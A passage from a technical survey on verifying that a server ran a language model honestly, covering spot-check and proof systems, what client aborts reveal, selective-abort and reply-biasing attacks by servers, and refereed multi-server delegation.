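The client picks new positions for each token of the reply, so a server that skips half the work on ten tokens in a row passes only about once in a billion tries. But a server that leaves out one token on a single step still has a 97% chance of passing. Encryption limits the damage, because the server can't see which word it's leaving out.

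With an encryption method called SIGMA, one pass through Llama-2-7B was about 15 times faster than with the fastest zero-knowledge proof. Most of that time goes to computing on encrypted data, so the sentinels add little for clients that want privacy anyway.

SVIP, published by Yifan Sun and colleagues in 2025, uses a secret instead of encryption. It trains an auxiliary task on the model's internal values, and the correct result depends on a secret that users have and the server doesn't. As Anchuri and colleagues point out, a trusted intermediary has to distribute the secrets and keep replacing them, because the server could pose as a user to learn them. Song cites rates below 5% for missed cheating and below 3% for false alarms. At a 3% false alarm rate, clients would abort about three in every 100 honest requests, which is high for a service people use all day. Baser and colleagues found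 that SVIP detected only 67% of their own attacks.

### FlashProve-Next and its 50% thresholds

FlashProve-Next, Song's own design, is a spot check for closed models. The server runs its usual floating-point software and records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step. It then commits to this record and proves that randomly chosen operations and token choices are correct, within a rounding margin computed for each operation. The proof is designed to hide the weights, any secret prompt, and which operations it covers.

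The guarantee has two public thresholds, σ for computation and ρ for tokens. Even if the server makes 2^64 attempts, there is at most a 2^-40 probability that the client ever accepts a reply in which at least a fraction σ of the computation is wrong or at least a fraction ρ of the tokens break the sampling rule. Song weights the computation by how much compute each operation takes, so a large matrix product counts for more than a small one. Both thresholds default to 0.5.

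The server draws separate samples from the computation on the prompt, the computation on the reply, and the choices of tokens. Without this separation, a server with a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply could use a cheap model for the entire reply, since the reply accounts for only about 5% of the computation. For a threshold of 0.5, each group needs 105 samples, because 2^64 · 0.5^105 = 2^-41. Song reserves the other half of the allowed error for the rest of the proof. Lower thresholds are more expensive:

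| Threshold | Samples per group | Samples in total | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The error of 2^-40 applies only to cheating above the thresholds, so it is a weaker guarantee than a similar bound for a complete proof. A server could replace just under half the tokens in every reply without violating it. Song acknowledges this, and argues that a provider would gain little from such mixing because it would have to keep both models running and would save less than half the cost. This is reasonable for a provider that wants to save money, but it doesn't apply to one that wants to change a particular answer. If one token in 1,000 is wrong, 105 samples miss it 90% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would take about 73,000 samples per group, so checking all 1,000 tokens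 would be less work.

Measuring how much of the computation is wrong also proved difficult. Any matrix times a list of zeros gives zeros, so a server can skip a layer, record zeros as its inputs and outputs, and pass the check of each matrix product. In one test, skipping half the layers saved 38% of the work, but only 0.01% of the computation counted as wrong. Song therefore also counts an operation as wrong if certain operations that feed into it are wrong, up to a fixed depth.

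Because the depth is fixed, a server could cheat by setting all the prompt's internal values to zero above some early layer. Song estimates that in an 80-layer model this could avoid about 70% of the work of reading the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. Song excludes this attack from the guarantee as too exotic and has not measured how much it would harm the replies.

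The design did well against coarser attacks. Converting the weights of a small model to 4 or 8 bits put 68% of the computation outside the rounding margins, before counting errors in earlier operations. None of 392,928 honest operations on two small models fell outside those margins. In a test of complete proofs, the client accepted the honest one and rejected all 13 false ones, which included runs with 4-bit weights, skipped layers and shortened contexts. These proofs used only 12 samples, which is enough when most of the computation is wrong, so the test does not show whether the client would detect small changes.

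These proofs are still slow even with sampling. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B, a reply that took 5.5 seconds to generate took 570 seconds to prove, about 103 times as long. This was a lighter version that uses 153 samples, takes its random choices from outside the server and has an error bound of 2^-20. *Sable* proves every step and takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own inference engine, but it doesn't hide the weights or keep the original floating-point arithmetic.

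Song proposes proving at most 1% of replies to keep the total cost of proving below the cost of serving. The rest would have no proof, and even a proven reply could contain errors below the thresholds.

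## What an abort tells the client

A client that aborts knows that it has no verified output, but it doesn't know why. To test *Sable* on a small model, Solberg altered every message of a valid proof in turn, and the client had to reject each altered proof. A strict check therefore gives the same ⊥ for a proof damaged on the way as for a forgery. The possible causes, and the evidence that could separate them, are these:

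| Cause | Evidence for it | Does a retry help? |
|---|---|---|
| The server returned a wrong output on purpose | A complete, undamaged proof fails | Only if the server is honest next time |
| A message got lost or damaged | The length or checksum is wrong, and a second copy passes | Usually |
| A chip made an error | The same request gives a different result when repeated | Usually |
| Honest rounding exceeded the tolerance | Many requests to the same setup fail | Not until someone changes the setup |
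| The function is undefined on this input | Anyone with the weights can rerun it and see | No |
| The server refused | An explicit message, or silence | Depends on the server |

Most of the evidence an abort gives the client is weak because a cheating server can imitate the innocent causes of an abort. It can cut the connection or send a damaged file instead of a proof that would fail.

Some failures help the client narrow down the cause. *Sable*'s client compares the weight commitment with the published one before it does any heavy computation. If the two differ, the proof is about another model, which may be cheaper to run or just newer than the version the client has on file. The client can also be at fault. The program that converts a model to integers uses floating-point arithmetic, so it may occasionally round a weight differently on different hardware. A client that computed the commitment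 itself could then reject every honest proof.

Song found that a default setting in the machine-learning library PyTorch makes honest runs exceed the tolerance. The setting lets a GPU keep some partial sums in 16 bits, while Song's rounding margins assume 32. On Qwen3-0.6B, this put 2,268 of 3,024 results from two types of matrix product outside the margins, by a factor of up to 31. Proofs from a server with this setting would keep failing until somebody changed it.

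An honest server can rule out several causes of an abort by checking its own proof before sending it. For *Sable*, the check takes less than a minute. If honest servers do this, a complete proof that arrives undamaged and still fails is stronger evidence of cheating than a missing proof.

Song wants clients to be able to look up innocent explanations for missing proofs. When a client asks for a proof, the server sends it or gives one of four other answers: pending, unavailable, blocked under a published policy, or none. After a crash, a hardware fault or a timeout that it can't recover from, the provider publishes an outage period for all customers in a declared group, so a client can check whether its missing proof falls within one. Numerical failures don't count as outages, and the provider has to disclose them and fix or withdraw the configuration. The provider writes the outage log itself,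 so an entry doesn't prove that anything broke. But a provider that used outages to hide cheating would have to announce them to everyone.

### Inputs with no correct output

*Sable*'s integer function is undefined on some inputs. One nonlinear step, for example, looks up its result in a table that covers whole numbers from −16,384 to 16,384. If the model produces a number outside this range, the table has no entry for it and f(x) is undefined. Other conditions limit the powers of two used to scale certain values and the size of the scaled values. An honest server that detects a violation of any of these conditions has to stop.

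For such an input, an honest run always aborts, so the completeness guarantee can only cover inputs on which the function is defined. To find out how often such inputs occur, Solberg ran all three models on 3.45 million tokens of real text from Wikipedia articles, school math problems and exam questions. Solberg also tried 160 sequences of 4,096 tokens meant to cause violations, such as a single token repeated throughout, random digits, and phrases typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. No input in either set violated a condition.

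This is weaker evidence than the number of tokens suggests. The real text consists of 3,464 sequences. Even if they were independent, finding no violations would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one sequence in 1,150 causes a violation. They are not independent, because all 1,319 math prompts begin with the same eight worked examples. The scan also covered only prompts, but a violation could occur while the model writes its reply.

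Some inputs that left the function undefined turned up during development. *Sable* now limits some of the scaling steps. Without these limits, the function would be undefined on any prompt that starts with one of seven rare tokens for Qwen3-32B, or one of two for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The limits did not change the models' predictions on Wikipedia text or their answers to the math problems. Someone who knows the weights could still search for other undefined inputs, and a server could then truthfully refuse them.

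With open weights, the client can check this excuse by running the function itself. This takes all the computation the client wanted to avoid, but it is only necessary after a refusal, and an auditor could do it instead. The client can't check if the weights are secret, so Song's design tries to rule out the problem in advance. Before publishing a model, the provider calculates a worst-case bound for every intermediate value. If any bound exceeds what the number format can hold, the configuration is unacceptable, so no prompt can later push a value out of range.

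### Why one abort does not prove cheating

Song's target is that an honest service fails to produce a proof for at most 2^-20 of its responses, or about one in a million, even if users write prompts designed to make it fail. At exactly this rate, a billion honest responses lead to about 950 false alarms. If the server also cheats on one response in a million and the client catches it every time, this adds 1,000 aborts, so a given abort is about as likely to be a false alarm as to be caused by cheating.

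Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If the server cheats on a fraction p of requests, honest runs fail with probability c, and a wrong output passes with probability s, then

Pr[the server cheated, given an abort] = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c).

The table shows this probability for two honest failure rates, with s close to zero. The higher rate, 2^-5 (about 3%), is Song's example for a single attempt to deliver a proof.

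| Honest failure rate | Cheats on 1 in a million | Cheats on 1 in 1,000 | Cheats on 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-20 | 51% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 2^-5 | 0.003% | 3.1% | 78% |

Even if the soundness error s is 2^-100, the client can infer little about the server from an abort unless the honest failure rate is low. That rate is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is at most 2^-20, a tester would need about 3.1 million honest responses in a row without a failure.

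The total number of aborts can be more informative than any single abort. If false alarms are independent and 950 are expected in a billion responses, the actual number will usually be within a few dozen of 950, so about 1,950 aborts would be far too many to be due to chance. But honest failures often come in groups, because one faulty GPU or one wrong setting can affect thousands of requests. A high total shows that something is wrong with the service, but the client still has to rule out innocent causes.

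### Trying again

Retrying makes honest failures less likely to leave the client without an answer. If attempts fail independently with probability c, then q attempts all fail with probability c^q. Song plans to reach the 2^-20 target by allowing up to four attempts at each proof, each with a failure probability of 2^-5. The provider stores several copies of the data and makes the attempts on separate machines so that one fault doesn't ruin all four. The calculation doesn't apply to a wrong setting or an undefined input, which would make every attempt fail. Song has not measured the failure rate of a single attempt.

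A cheating server benefits from retries too. After q attempts, the bound on its chance of success is qs, as with private attempts at hashing. For s = 2^-40, a thousand attempts raise the bound to only about 2^-30, but a program that retried every second for a year would raise it to about one in 35,000. With a weak check that misses 10% of wrong outputs, seven attempts give the server a better than even chance. The client therefore needs to cap the number of retries and should choose s so that qs is acceptable when q reaches the cap.

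In an interactive proof, the client must also pick new challenges for every attempt. If it reused the old ones, the server would know them in advance and could make the client accept a false result, as in the earlier sum-check example.

With a non-interactive proof, the server can already make attempts in private, so a few more requests from the client hardly matter. Song's allowance of 2^64 attempts covers the whole life of the service, including abandoned and retried proofs.

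When the client retries, it should keep the same random number for the sampling seed. In *Sable*, a new number would produce a new reply, so a server could choose among replies by refusing repeatedly. At temperature zero, an honest *Sable* server always produces the same proof for the same request, so if two failed proofs differ, at least one did not come from an honest, fault-free run. If they are identical, a random fault is unlikely and another retry is probably pointless.

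Retrying until one attempt passes is only one way to combine several checks. The client could also require every check to pass, or a majority. Suppose a single check misses 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 3% of honest ones, close to the limits reported for SVIP, and the client runs three independent checks:

| Rule | Wrong output accepted | Honest output rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 3% |
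| All three must pass | 0.0125% | 8.7% |
| Any one may pass | 14.3% | 0.0027% |
| At least two must pass | 0.73% | 0.26% |

Requiring all three checks to pass lowers the soundness error but rejects honest servers more often, and requiring only one to pass does the opposite. The majority rule lowers both errors here, but it takes three checks and still misses more wrong outputs than requiring all three to pass. *Maverick* avoids this tradeoff because its check never rejects a correct matrix product.

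### When to check, and how long to wait

If the server sends nothing, the client has to decide when to give up. *Sable* takes 92.5 seconds to prove a text of 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B, so a client that waited only one minute would abort on every honest proof of that length. Waiting longer reduces false alarms but gives a cheating server more time to search for a lucky hash. Doubling the wait only doubles the number of attempts, which reduces security by one bit.

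Song's server releases each proof at a fixed time, even if the proof is ready earlier, so that the delay reveals nothing about the hidden computation. Because the release time is fixed, an honest client also knows when a proof is late. A late proof can still be valid, but by then the client may have sent its request elsewhere.

The client must also decide whether to show the text before checking it. *Maverick* offers both options. In real-time verification, the client checks each token before displaying it. In optimistic verification, as Merbaum and colleagues call it, the client displays tokens as they arrive and checks them together at the end.

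Delaying the checks until the end saves little time. A check takes less than 10 milliseconds, and the client can usually do it while it waits for more data from the server. For Qwen3-32B, late checking made the laptop 6–7% faster, and only after prompts of 2,048 tokens or more. The largest gain was 8%, for Llama 4 on the desktop. The time until the first token appeared was practically unchanged.

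With late checking, the client checks only random sums over all the tokens, so a failure shows which weight matrix was involved but not which token. The client therefore has to discard the whole reply. With real-time checks, every token before the abort is correct, though a reply that stops partway can still mislead.

When a system proves a finished reply, the client can't check each token as it appears. For the 4,096-token text, the *Sable* client needs another 19 seconds to check the proof, so it gets the result nearly two minutes after the reply. The client can hide the text until then or show it as unverified.

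Soundness covers only what the client outputs after the check. If the client shows an answer before checking it, a person might read that two medicines are safe together and take them, and the proof might fail two minutes later. The client then aborts, as the protocol requires, but the person has already acted on a wrong answer.

The same applies to an agent, a program that lets a model take actions such as sending email or making payments. If an agent acts every ten seconds without waiting for proofs, it will have taken about eleven more steps by the time the first proof fails. Some of these steps will probably depend on the rejected text, even if their own proofs are valid, because a proof shows only that the model responded correctly to the prompt it received. The agent can discard a draft or restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back an email it has sent.

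Waiting for every proof would add more than an hour and a half to a 50-step task. It would be faster to let the agent continue with steps it can undo and make it wait only before steps it can't. Before making a payment, for example, it would need valid proofs for the reply that ordered the payment and for all the earlier replies that led to it.

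## What a malicious server can gain by causing aborts

Soundness limits how often a client accepts a wrong output, but not how often the client outputs ⊥. A malicious server can therefore make the client abort on any request it chooses. It can withhold its reply, send a damaged proof, or send a reply that passes the check only under some condition. What the server gains depends on the protocol.

### Withholding the answer

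The simplest gain is denial of service. A server can refuse requests that cost more to process than they earn, or prompts on a subject its owner dislikes.

No protocol with a single server can prevent that server from causing an abort. If one could, the client would get f(x) even if the server never sent a message. The client could then compute f(x) alone by running its half of the protocol as if the server were silent. But the client's half is supposed to take less work than computing f, so the client would not need a server.

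A better-known impossibility result looks similar but concerns fairness. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considers two parties who flip a coin over a network. Both want the result, and if one quits, the other must still output a bit. In a simple protocol, Alice commits to a random bit, Bob replies with a random bit, and Alice opens her commitment. The result is 1 if the two bits differ. Alice learns the result first, so if she wants a 1 and sees a 0, she can quit, and Bob has to flip a coin of his own. This strategy gives Alice a 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

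More rounds reduce this advantage but can't remove it. In every round, each party can work out the default bit it would output if the other quit at that point. The two default bits are independent before any messages are sent but must agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε at the end, so their agreement has to rise at some point. A party can exploit that rise by using its own default bit to decide whether to quit at once or one round later. Cleve lists 4r + 1 cheating strategies for a protocol with r rounds and shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one strategy achieves that bias. If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2, and this lower bound is 1.2% for 10 rounds and about 0.01% for 1,000.

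In verifiable computation, the server doesn't need an output from the client, and the client may output ⊥ when the server quits. If the protocol is sound, the client almost never gets a wrong output, but it may get no output at all. In Cleve's coin-flipping setting, by contrast, the honest party always gets a bit, though the bit may be biased.

The client can respond to refusals by going elsewhere, but adding servers doesn't automatically help. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system in which a few servers add up private data from many users, such as how many phones have a certain app. Each user splits a value into random-looking shares, one per server, so a single honest server is enough to protect everyone's privacy, but the total is reliable only if all the servers are honest. To compute the total after losing one server, the others would need enough information to reconstruct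 each user's value too. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh decided that protecting the total against malicious servers would sacrifice too much privacy and speed. They suggest removing a faulty server by other means, since there are only a few and their administrators are known.

A server can also waste the client's time. *Sable*'s client rejects a crude fake early, but a server can make one valid proof and damage only the last piece of data the client checks. The client then spends up to a minute on the full verification before it aborts. Making more damaged copies takes the server almost no work, which is another reason to cap the number of attempts.

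Refusals can also undermine penalties. If a server pays $100 for a proof that fails and nothing for a proof that never arrives, one that has cheated will not send the proof. To prevent this, the penalty for a missing proof has to be just as high, so an honest server also pays $100 if a crash stops it from sending its proof.

### Learning a secret from the client's verdict

Some checks reuse one secret across many requests. A server may be able to learn the secret by altering its replies slightly and watching which ones the client rejects. The Gennaro–Gentry–Parno scheme has this weakness.

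Its client reuses one garbled circuit and accepts only the two random keys of each output wire, which the server handles in encrypted form. Suppose the circuit has one output bit, with 128-bit keys K₀ for 0 and K₁ for 1. A server that learns the client's verdicts can attack as follows:

1. It waits for a request whose output it knows to be 0. It evaluates the garbled circuit as usual, which gives it K₀ in encrypted form.
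2. Still working on encrypted data, it applies a small extra program. If the first bit of the key is 0, the program leaves the key alone. If the first bit is 1, the program flips the last bit of the key.
3. The client decrypts the reply. If the first bit was 0, it finds K₀ and accepts. Otherwise it finds a string that is neither K₀ nor K₁ and aborts.
4. The server does the same for the other bits of K₀, and then for K₁ with requests whose output is 1.

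After 256 requests, about half of which end in an abort, the server has both keys. From then on, it can skip the computation and encrypt either key with the public key that comes with each request, and the client will accept. It can also make the client abort only when the encrypted output is K₁, so that whether the client aborts reveals a result the encryption was meant to hide.

The original definition avoids this attack by assuming that the server never learns the verdict, but a client can easily reveal it by retrying, complaining or asking for a refund. If the client paid only for answers that pass the check, an idea mentioned in the section on spot checks, the server would learn every verdict. A client that wanted to keep its verdicts secret would have to keep using and paying a server that had just failed the check.

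Choi and colleagues suggest that the client stop using a server after one faulty reply. This works because each probe has an even chance of causing an abort, so the server learns, on average, about two bits of the keys before it loses the client. However, a failure in an honest run also forces the client to leave the server or repeat the slow setup that Parno describes. If one honest run in 1,000 fails, the client needs a new setup about every 1,000 requests, so outsourcing saves no computation if the setup takes more work than 1,000 runs of f.

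*Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) reduces the work of a new setup. The client encrypts its input several times and mixes the copies with encrypted test inputs whose results it already has. It accepts if the test results are right and the copies all give the same answer. To cheat, the server must falsify the results for all the copies and none of the tests, although it can't tell them apart. With 20 copies and 20 tests in random order, its chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 138 billion.

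To use the same tests for many requests, the client hides the whole exchange under another layer of homomorphic encryption. The tests must then stay secret for as long as they are reused, and soundness again holds only while the server doesn't learn of a rejection. In the first version of the scheme, the client computes the test results itself, which takes at least as much work as running f. In the second, it gets the results with a server's help in a four-message exchange, so it can create new tests after every rejection and has no reason to hide whether it accepted an answer. A third version avoids the wait for new tests, but both sides have to keep records between requests, and the client accepts an honest server's answers only if faults are rare.

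Other reused secrets leak much more slowly. In Slalom, the client keeps a secret list r and uses it to check a random weighted sum of the server's results. Suppose the server adds 1 to the first result and k to the second. The check passes only if r₁ + k·r₂ = 0, which normally holds for a single value of k. In a field with about 2^31 elements, the server would need around a billion attempts on average to find that k, and far more if the client uses two secret lists. The Gennaro–Gentry–Parno scheme leaks faster because homomorphic encryption lets the server choose a condition that holds half the time, so each verdict reveals as much as possible.

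With *Sable*, the verdict reveals nothing about the client, because the check uses no secrets and the server can run it before sending the proof.

### Security against selective abort

An abort is selective if the server makes it depend on something the server should not know, such as a key or the client's input. To rule out such attacks, a definition of soundness can give the server a verification oracle, which lets it submit any responses before its final attempt to cheat and learn whether the client would accept each one. Under this definition, the server can break the soundness of the Gennaro–Gentry–Parno scheme after 256 queries.

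*Multi-Client Verifiable Computation with Stronger Security Guarantees* (Gordon, Katz and colleagues, 2015) extends the ideal world of security with abort to several clients, such as sensors spread over a wide area. Each client holds part of the input and talks only to the server. The trusted party tells the server only that each client has sent its input. The adversary then chooses, separately for each client, whether that client receives the correct output ("ok") or an abort ("fail").

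Real attacks must again be indistinguishable from ideal ones, even to someone who sees which clients aborted. Suppose the output is a diagnosis, and a server can alter its reply so that the client aborts only if the patient is ill. The aborts would then match the diagnoses, a pattern the adversary couldn't produce in the ideal world, where it must choose between "ok" and "fail" without seeing any inputs. So a protocol that allows this attack doesn't meet the definition. The server may still cause aborts at random, or give one client its answer and refuse another.

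Gordon and colleagues build a protocol that meets this standard from attribute-based encryption, in which a key opens a message only if the data attached to the message satisfy a condition. For each output bit, the client encrypts two messages. The server can open only the one that matches the correct bit, and it returns that message as evidence. Because the client encrypts new messages for every request, learning whether it accepted one reply doesn't help the server forge the next. Further encryption hides the inputs.

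Besides heavier cryptography, this protocol requires that the server not collude with any client. A server that colludes with one of two clients can keep the honest client's encoded input and repeatedly run the computation with different inputs for its partner. The ideal world allows this, but Gordon and colleagues prove that for general functions no protocol can limit the server to these repeated runs, even if the colluding client follows the protocol. Such a protocol would let someone publish a program that people could run but learn nothing else about, which cryptographers had already shown to be impossible in general. If the clients don't need to hide their inputs, protection against collusion is possible, for example with SNARKs.

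### Refusing until the answer is favorable

When a language model samples at random, a server can gain by refusing to deliver some replies, without sending anything false. Once a *Sable* server has the client's random number for the sampling seed, it can generate the reply and read it before deciding whether to deliver it. If the client tries again with a new number, the server can generate another reply and choose again. Soundness does not prevent this, because each reply the server delivers is a correct output with a valid proof.

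Suppose the server refuses a fraction φ of replies, and the client keeps retrying with new numbers until it gets one. Every kind of reply that the server is willing to deliver then becomes 1/(1 − φ) times as likely:

| Share of replies refused | Favored reply, honestly 1% | Favored reply, honestly 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 55.6% |
| 50% | 2% | 100% |
| 99% | 100% | already 100% |

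If the server refuses a fraction φ of replies, no outcome's probability among the delivered replies can change by more than φ. If the model gives an answer with probability a, refusing other answers raises this probability by at most aφ/(1 − φ). This increase is no more than φ because the server delivers every reply with the favored answer, so a ≤ 1 − φ. The change reaches φ when the refused replies are exactly those with a particular outcome, whose probability then falls from φ to zero.

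A server therefore needs far fewer refusals to suppress a rare answer than to promote one. If a model warns against a sponsor's product in 1% of its replies, the server can eliminate the warning by refusing one request in 100, which looks like ordinary unreliability. To make every reply recommend a product that the model recommends 1% of the time, the server would have to refuse 99 requests for each one it answers.

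A cap on retries limits how often the server can abort, but the server can still bias the reply heavily. If the client allows four attempts, a malicious server can abort the first three whenever they don't produce the reply it favors, then deliver the fourth whatever it is. A reply that an honest server would return 50% of the time then reaches the client 94% of the time.

*Sable* proposes two defenses. The first is to count refusals for each prompt. If an honest server fails on only one request in a million, a server that refuses 1% of requests stands out within a few hundred. If an honest server fails on 3% of requests, it takes about 3,600 requests to distinguish that rate from 4% with a 5% chance of error either way. Someone who sends a prompt only once can't measure its refusal rate alone.

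The second defense is for the client to reveal its random number only after the server has promised to answer. The server can still refuse, but only by breaking its promise. Somebody must be able to enforce that promise, and an honest server also breaks it when a machine crashes.

Reusing the same random number for retries, as the previous section recommended, also helps. But the seed also depends on the prompt, so a user who rewords the question gives the server a new draw. At temperature zero, the server has no draws to choose from, but the client loses the variety that sampling provides.

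Song's design uses random numbers from both the client and the server. The server could therefore privately try different seeds and choose among them. It would have to run the model for each one, but the client would see no refusals. Song's guarantee does not cover this kind of manipulation.

### What an honest provider's failures reveal

Refusals can also leak the provider's secrets to its customers. Suppose an honest run in Song's system occasionally rounds a number outside the allowed margin, so the provider can't produce a proof. Whether this happens depends on values that the proofs are meant to hide, so a missing proof reveals something about them. Zero knowledge requires that a customer could generate everything it sees without knowing the secrets. Here it couldn't, because it wouldn't know when to leave out a proof.

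Song concludes that strict zero knowledge allows no numerical failures. At a failure rate of 2^-20 per response, an attacker who sends 2^20 requests, about a million, gains an advantage that doesn't shrink as the security parameter grows.

In the simplest case, the provider uses one of two system prompts, A or B. Runs with A fail at a rate of 2^-20, and runs with B never fail, so a single failure reveals that the prompt is A. If it is A, 2^20 requests (about a million) have about a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. At a tenth of a cent per request, the attack costs about $1,000.

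An attacker can distinguish two secrets, A and B, only if the failures under A differ from those under B. If B fails twice as often as A, the attacker needs about 17 million requests to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error either way. If the rates differ by only 1%, it needs about 110 billion. No number of requests would be enough if A and B were equally likely to fail on every prompt, but this is implausible because the rounding depends on the hidden values. Two system prompts with the same overall failure rate would probably fail on different requests, and an attacker who found a request that often fails could send it again later to see whether the provider had changed something.

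Events that happen once in 2^20 requests also reveal little information, at most about 21 bits over 2^20 requests. In principle, this is enough to pick out one of two million candidate system prompts, but far too little to steal a model's weights. The danger is greater if the attacker finds prompts that fail about half the time, because each request could then reveal up to one bit. Song's argument therefore holds for the strict definition, but the practical harm depends on how well an attacker can find such prompts.

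With an open model and a prompt that the client knows in full, as in *Sable*, a failure reveals nothing that the client couldn't compute for itself. For closed models, Song defends against leaks by setting the margins so wide that no honest run can exceed them. This assumes that the GPU software's rounding errors stay within published limits. The PyTorch default described in the previous section breaks that assumption, and tests found a second problem in SiLU, a nonlinear step that computes x/(1 + e^-x). When x is below about −88.7, the exponential overflows and PyTorch returns exactly zero. Song had allowed an error of 2^-126 for values this close to zero, but a real run exceeded this limit by a factor of five, so Song raised it to 2^-120.

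Later tests on five models found no failures in 1.85 million blocks of matrix operations. Even if the blocks were independent, this would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 600,000 fails. A proof with 210 samples of the computation could then still fail about one time in 3,000, which is far from the required rate of zero. Wider margins would make failures less likely, but they would also let a cheating server make larger changes without being caught. Providers also have to avoid faster GPU settings that round more coarsely.

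A provider might try to hide a numerical failure by declaring an outage for all its customers. Song rejects this because the outage would depend on the hidden values, so the public log would leak the same information as the missing proof. A customer who found one failing prompt could also use it to shut down the service for everyone in the group. An outage preserves secrecy only if the provider bases the decision on public information, such as a bug it found in offline tests. Song's rules require the provider to change the configuration after a numerical failure, which at least limits the leak to requests made before the change.

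## Getting a correct answer when one server cheats

If a client's only server cheats, the best the client can do is abort. With several servers, the client can try to get f(x) even if some of them cheat. Cryptographers call this guaranteed output delivery. Because any server can stop responding, the guarantee always needs an assumption about the other servers.

The client can ask k servers in turn until one sends a proof that passes. If at least one server is honest, the client gets f(x) with probability at least 1 − c − (k − 1)s, because the honest server fails with probability at most c and each of the others gets a wrong output accepted with probability at most s. Even if every server cheats, the client will almost certainly abort rather than accept a wrong output.

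The drawback is the computation the proofs require. A majority vote among three servers needs no proofs, but it gives the wrong answer if two servers collude. Refereed delegation also needs no proofs, and it gives the correct answer as long as one server is honest.

### Searching for the disputed step

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) have two servers run the same program on the same input. If the outputs match, the client accepts, because one of them came from an honest server. If they differ, the client acts as referee.

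A program's state is everything in its memory and registers, and each step turns one state into the next. The two servers start from the same state and end in different ones, so there must be a step before which their states agree and after which they differ. For a trace of 2^20 steps, or 1,048,576, the client finds such a step as follows:

1. It asks both servers for a hash of their state after step 524,288, halfway through.
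2. If the hashes match, it continues with the second half of the trace. If not, it continues with the first half.
3. It asks for the hashes at the middle of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, one step is left.
4. It carries out this step itself and rejects the server whose result is wrong.

Suppose one server's trace goes wrong at step 700,000 and stays wrong. The servers' hashes match at step 524,288, differ at 786,432, match at 655,360 and differ at 720,896. After 20 rounds, the client knows that the servers agree after step 699,999 and disagree after step 700,000. The servers have sent the client 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. Each hash is the root of a Merkle tree, so the servers can show the client just the few memory entries that the disputed step uses.

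Lying about the hashes doesn't help the cheating server. Its starting state is right and its final state is wrong, so any list of hashes it sends must contain a step that doesn't follow from the one before. It could avoid detection only by finding two states with the same hash, so the protocol is computationally sound. Stopping halfway doesn't help either, because the client then accepts the other server's output. But an honest server that crashes during a dispute loses in the same way, so "honest" must include staying online.

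The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also gives a one-round protocol for computations that parallelize well. This protocol is statistically sound, while all one-round protocols with a single server known at the time were only computationally sound.

If both servers cheat, the client has no protection. They can return the same wrong output, and if their wrong outputs differ, the client exposes one server and accepts the other's wrong output. If each server cheated independently on 5% of requests, both would cheat on 0.25%. But servers that share hardware or software may fail on the same requests.

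The computation must also be deterministic. If two honest servers add the same floating-point numbers in different orders, their states differ, and the search leads to a step that both carried out honestly. The client's own result for that step can match at most one of theirs, so the client rejects at least one honest server. For a language model that samples its tokens, the servers also need the same seed.

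### Refereeing a neural network

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the search to neural network training, where one step can change many gigabytes rather than the few bytes changed by a step of an ordinary processor. Hashing the weights and training data structures of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, too long to repeat after every step. The servers therefore save only occasional checkpoints. In a dispute, they rerun the training between two of these checkpoints and save new ones closer together. With 20 checkpoints at each level, this repeats less than 6% of the training.

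Once the client has found the disputed training or inference step, it looks for the first operator, such as a single matrix product, on which the servers' records differ. Each record names the operation and contains hashes of its inputs and outputs. If the operations differ, the client compares them with the model it specified. If the inputs differ, each server has to show which earlier result its inputs came from. The client recomputes the operator only if the outputs alone differ, and doing so takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

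Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that performs floating-point operations in the same order on every GPU, so that honest servers agree bit for bit. The table shows how much longer inference took with RepOps than with PyTorch's usual routines. The last column doubles the total because two servers do the work.

| Model and GPU | Extra time with RepOps | Two servers, compared with one ordinary run |
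|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 3.2 times |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 | 218% | 6.4 times |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 4.0 times |

This is far less than the 41 to 50 times that *Sable* needs for a proof, although the baselines differ. The RepOps figures are for 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, but providers usually serve large models in lower precision across several GPUs. More recently, Anchuri and colleagues added a refereed protocol to their spot checks. It also uses two competing servers and a logarithmic number of rounds.

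### A vote with a tolerance

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for identical results. It describes an open network of GPU owners who serve a model together. For each request, a publicly checkable random draw decides who generates the reply and who verifies it. The verifiers read the prompt and the finished reply in one pass, compare their internal values with the ones the server committed to, and vote. The comparison allows small rounding differences, so the client gets an acceptable output rather than a unique correct one.

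According to Wang and colleagues, verifying a reply takes about 1% of the resources needed to generate it. Their formula divides the prompt's length by the length of the whole text, which gives 1% only when the reply is 99 times as long as the prompt. The one-pass check saves time because the GPU loads each weight once for all the tokens instead of once per token. But it performs about as many multiplications as generating the text, so it saves less time compared with a busy server that generates many replies together.

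Since most replies are honest, a lazy verifier could skip the recomputation and always vote yes. To prevent this, verifiers commit to the values they recomputed before a random draw selects which values they must reveal. A verifier whose values are too far off loses a deposit.

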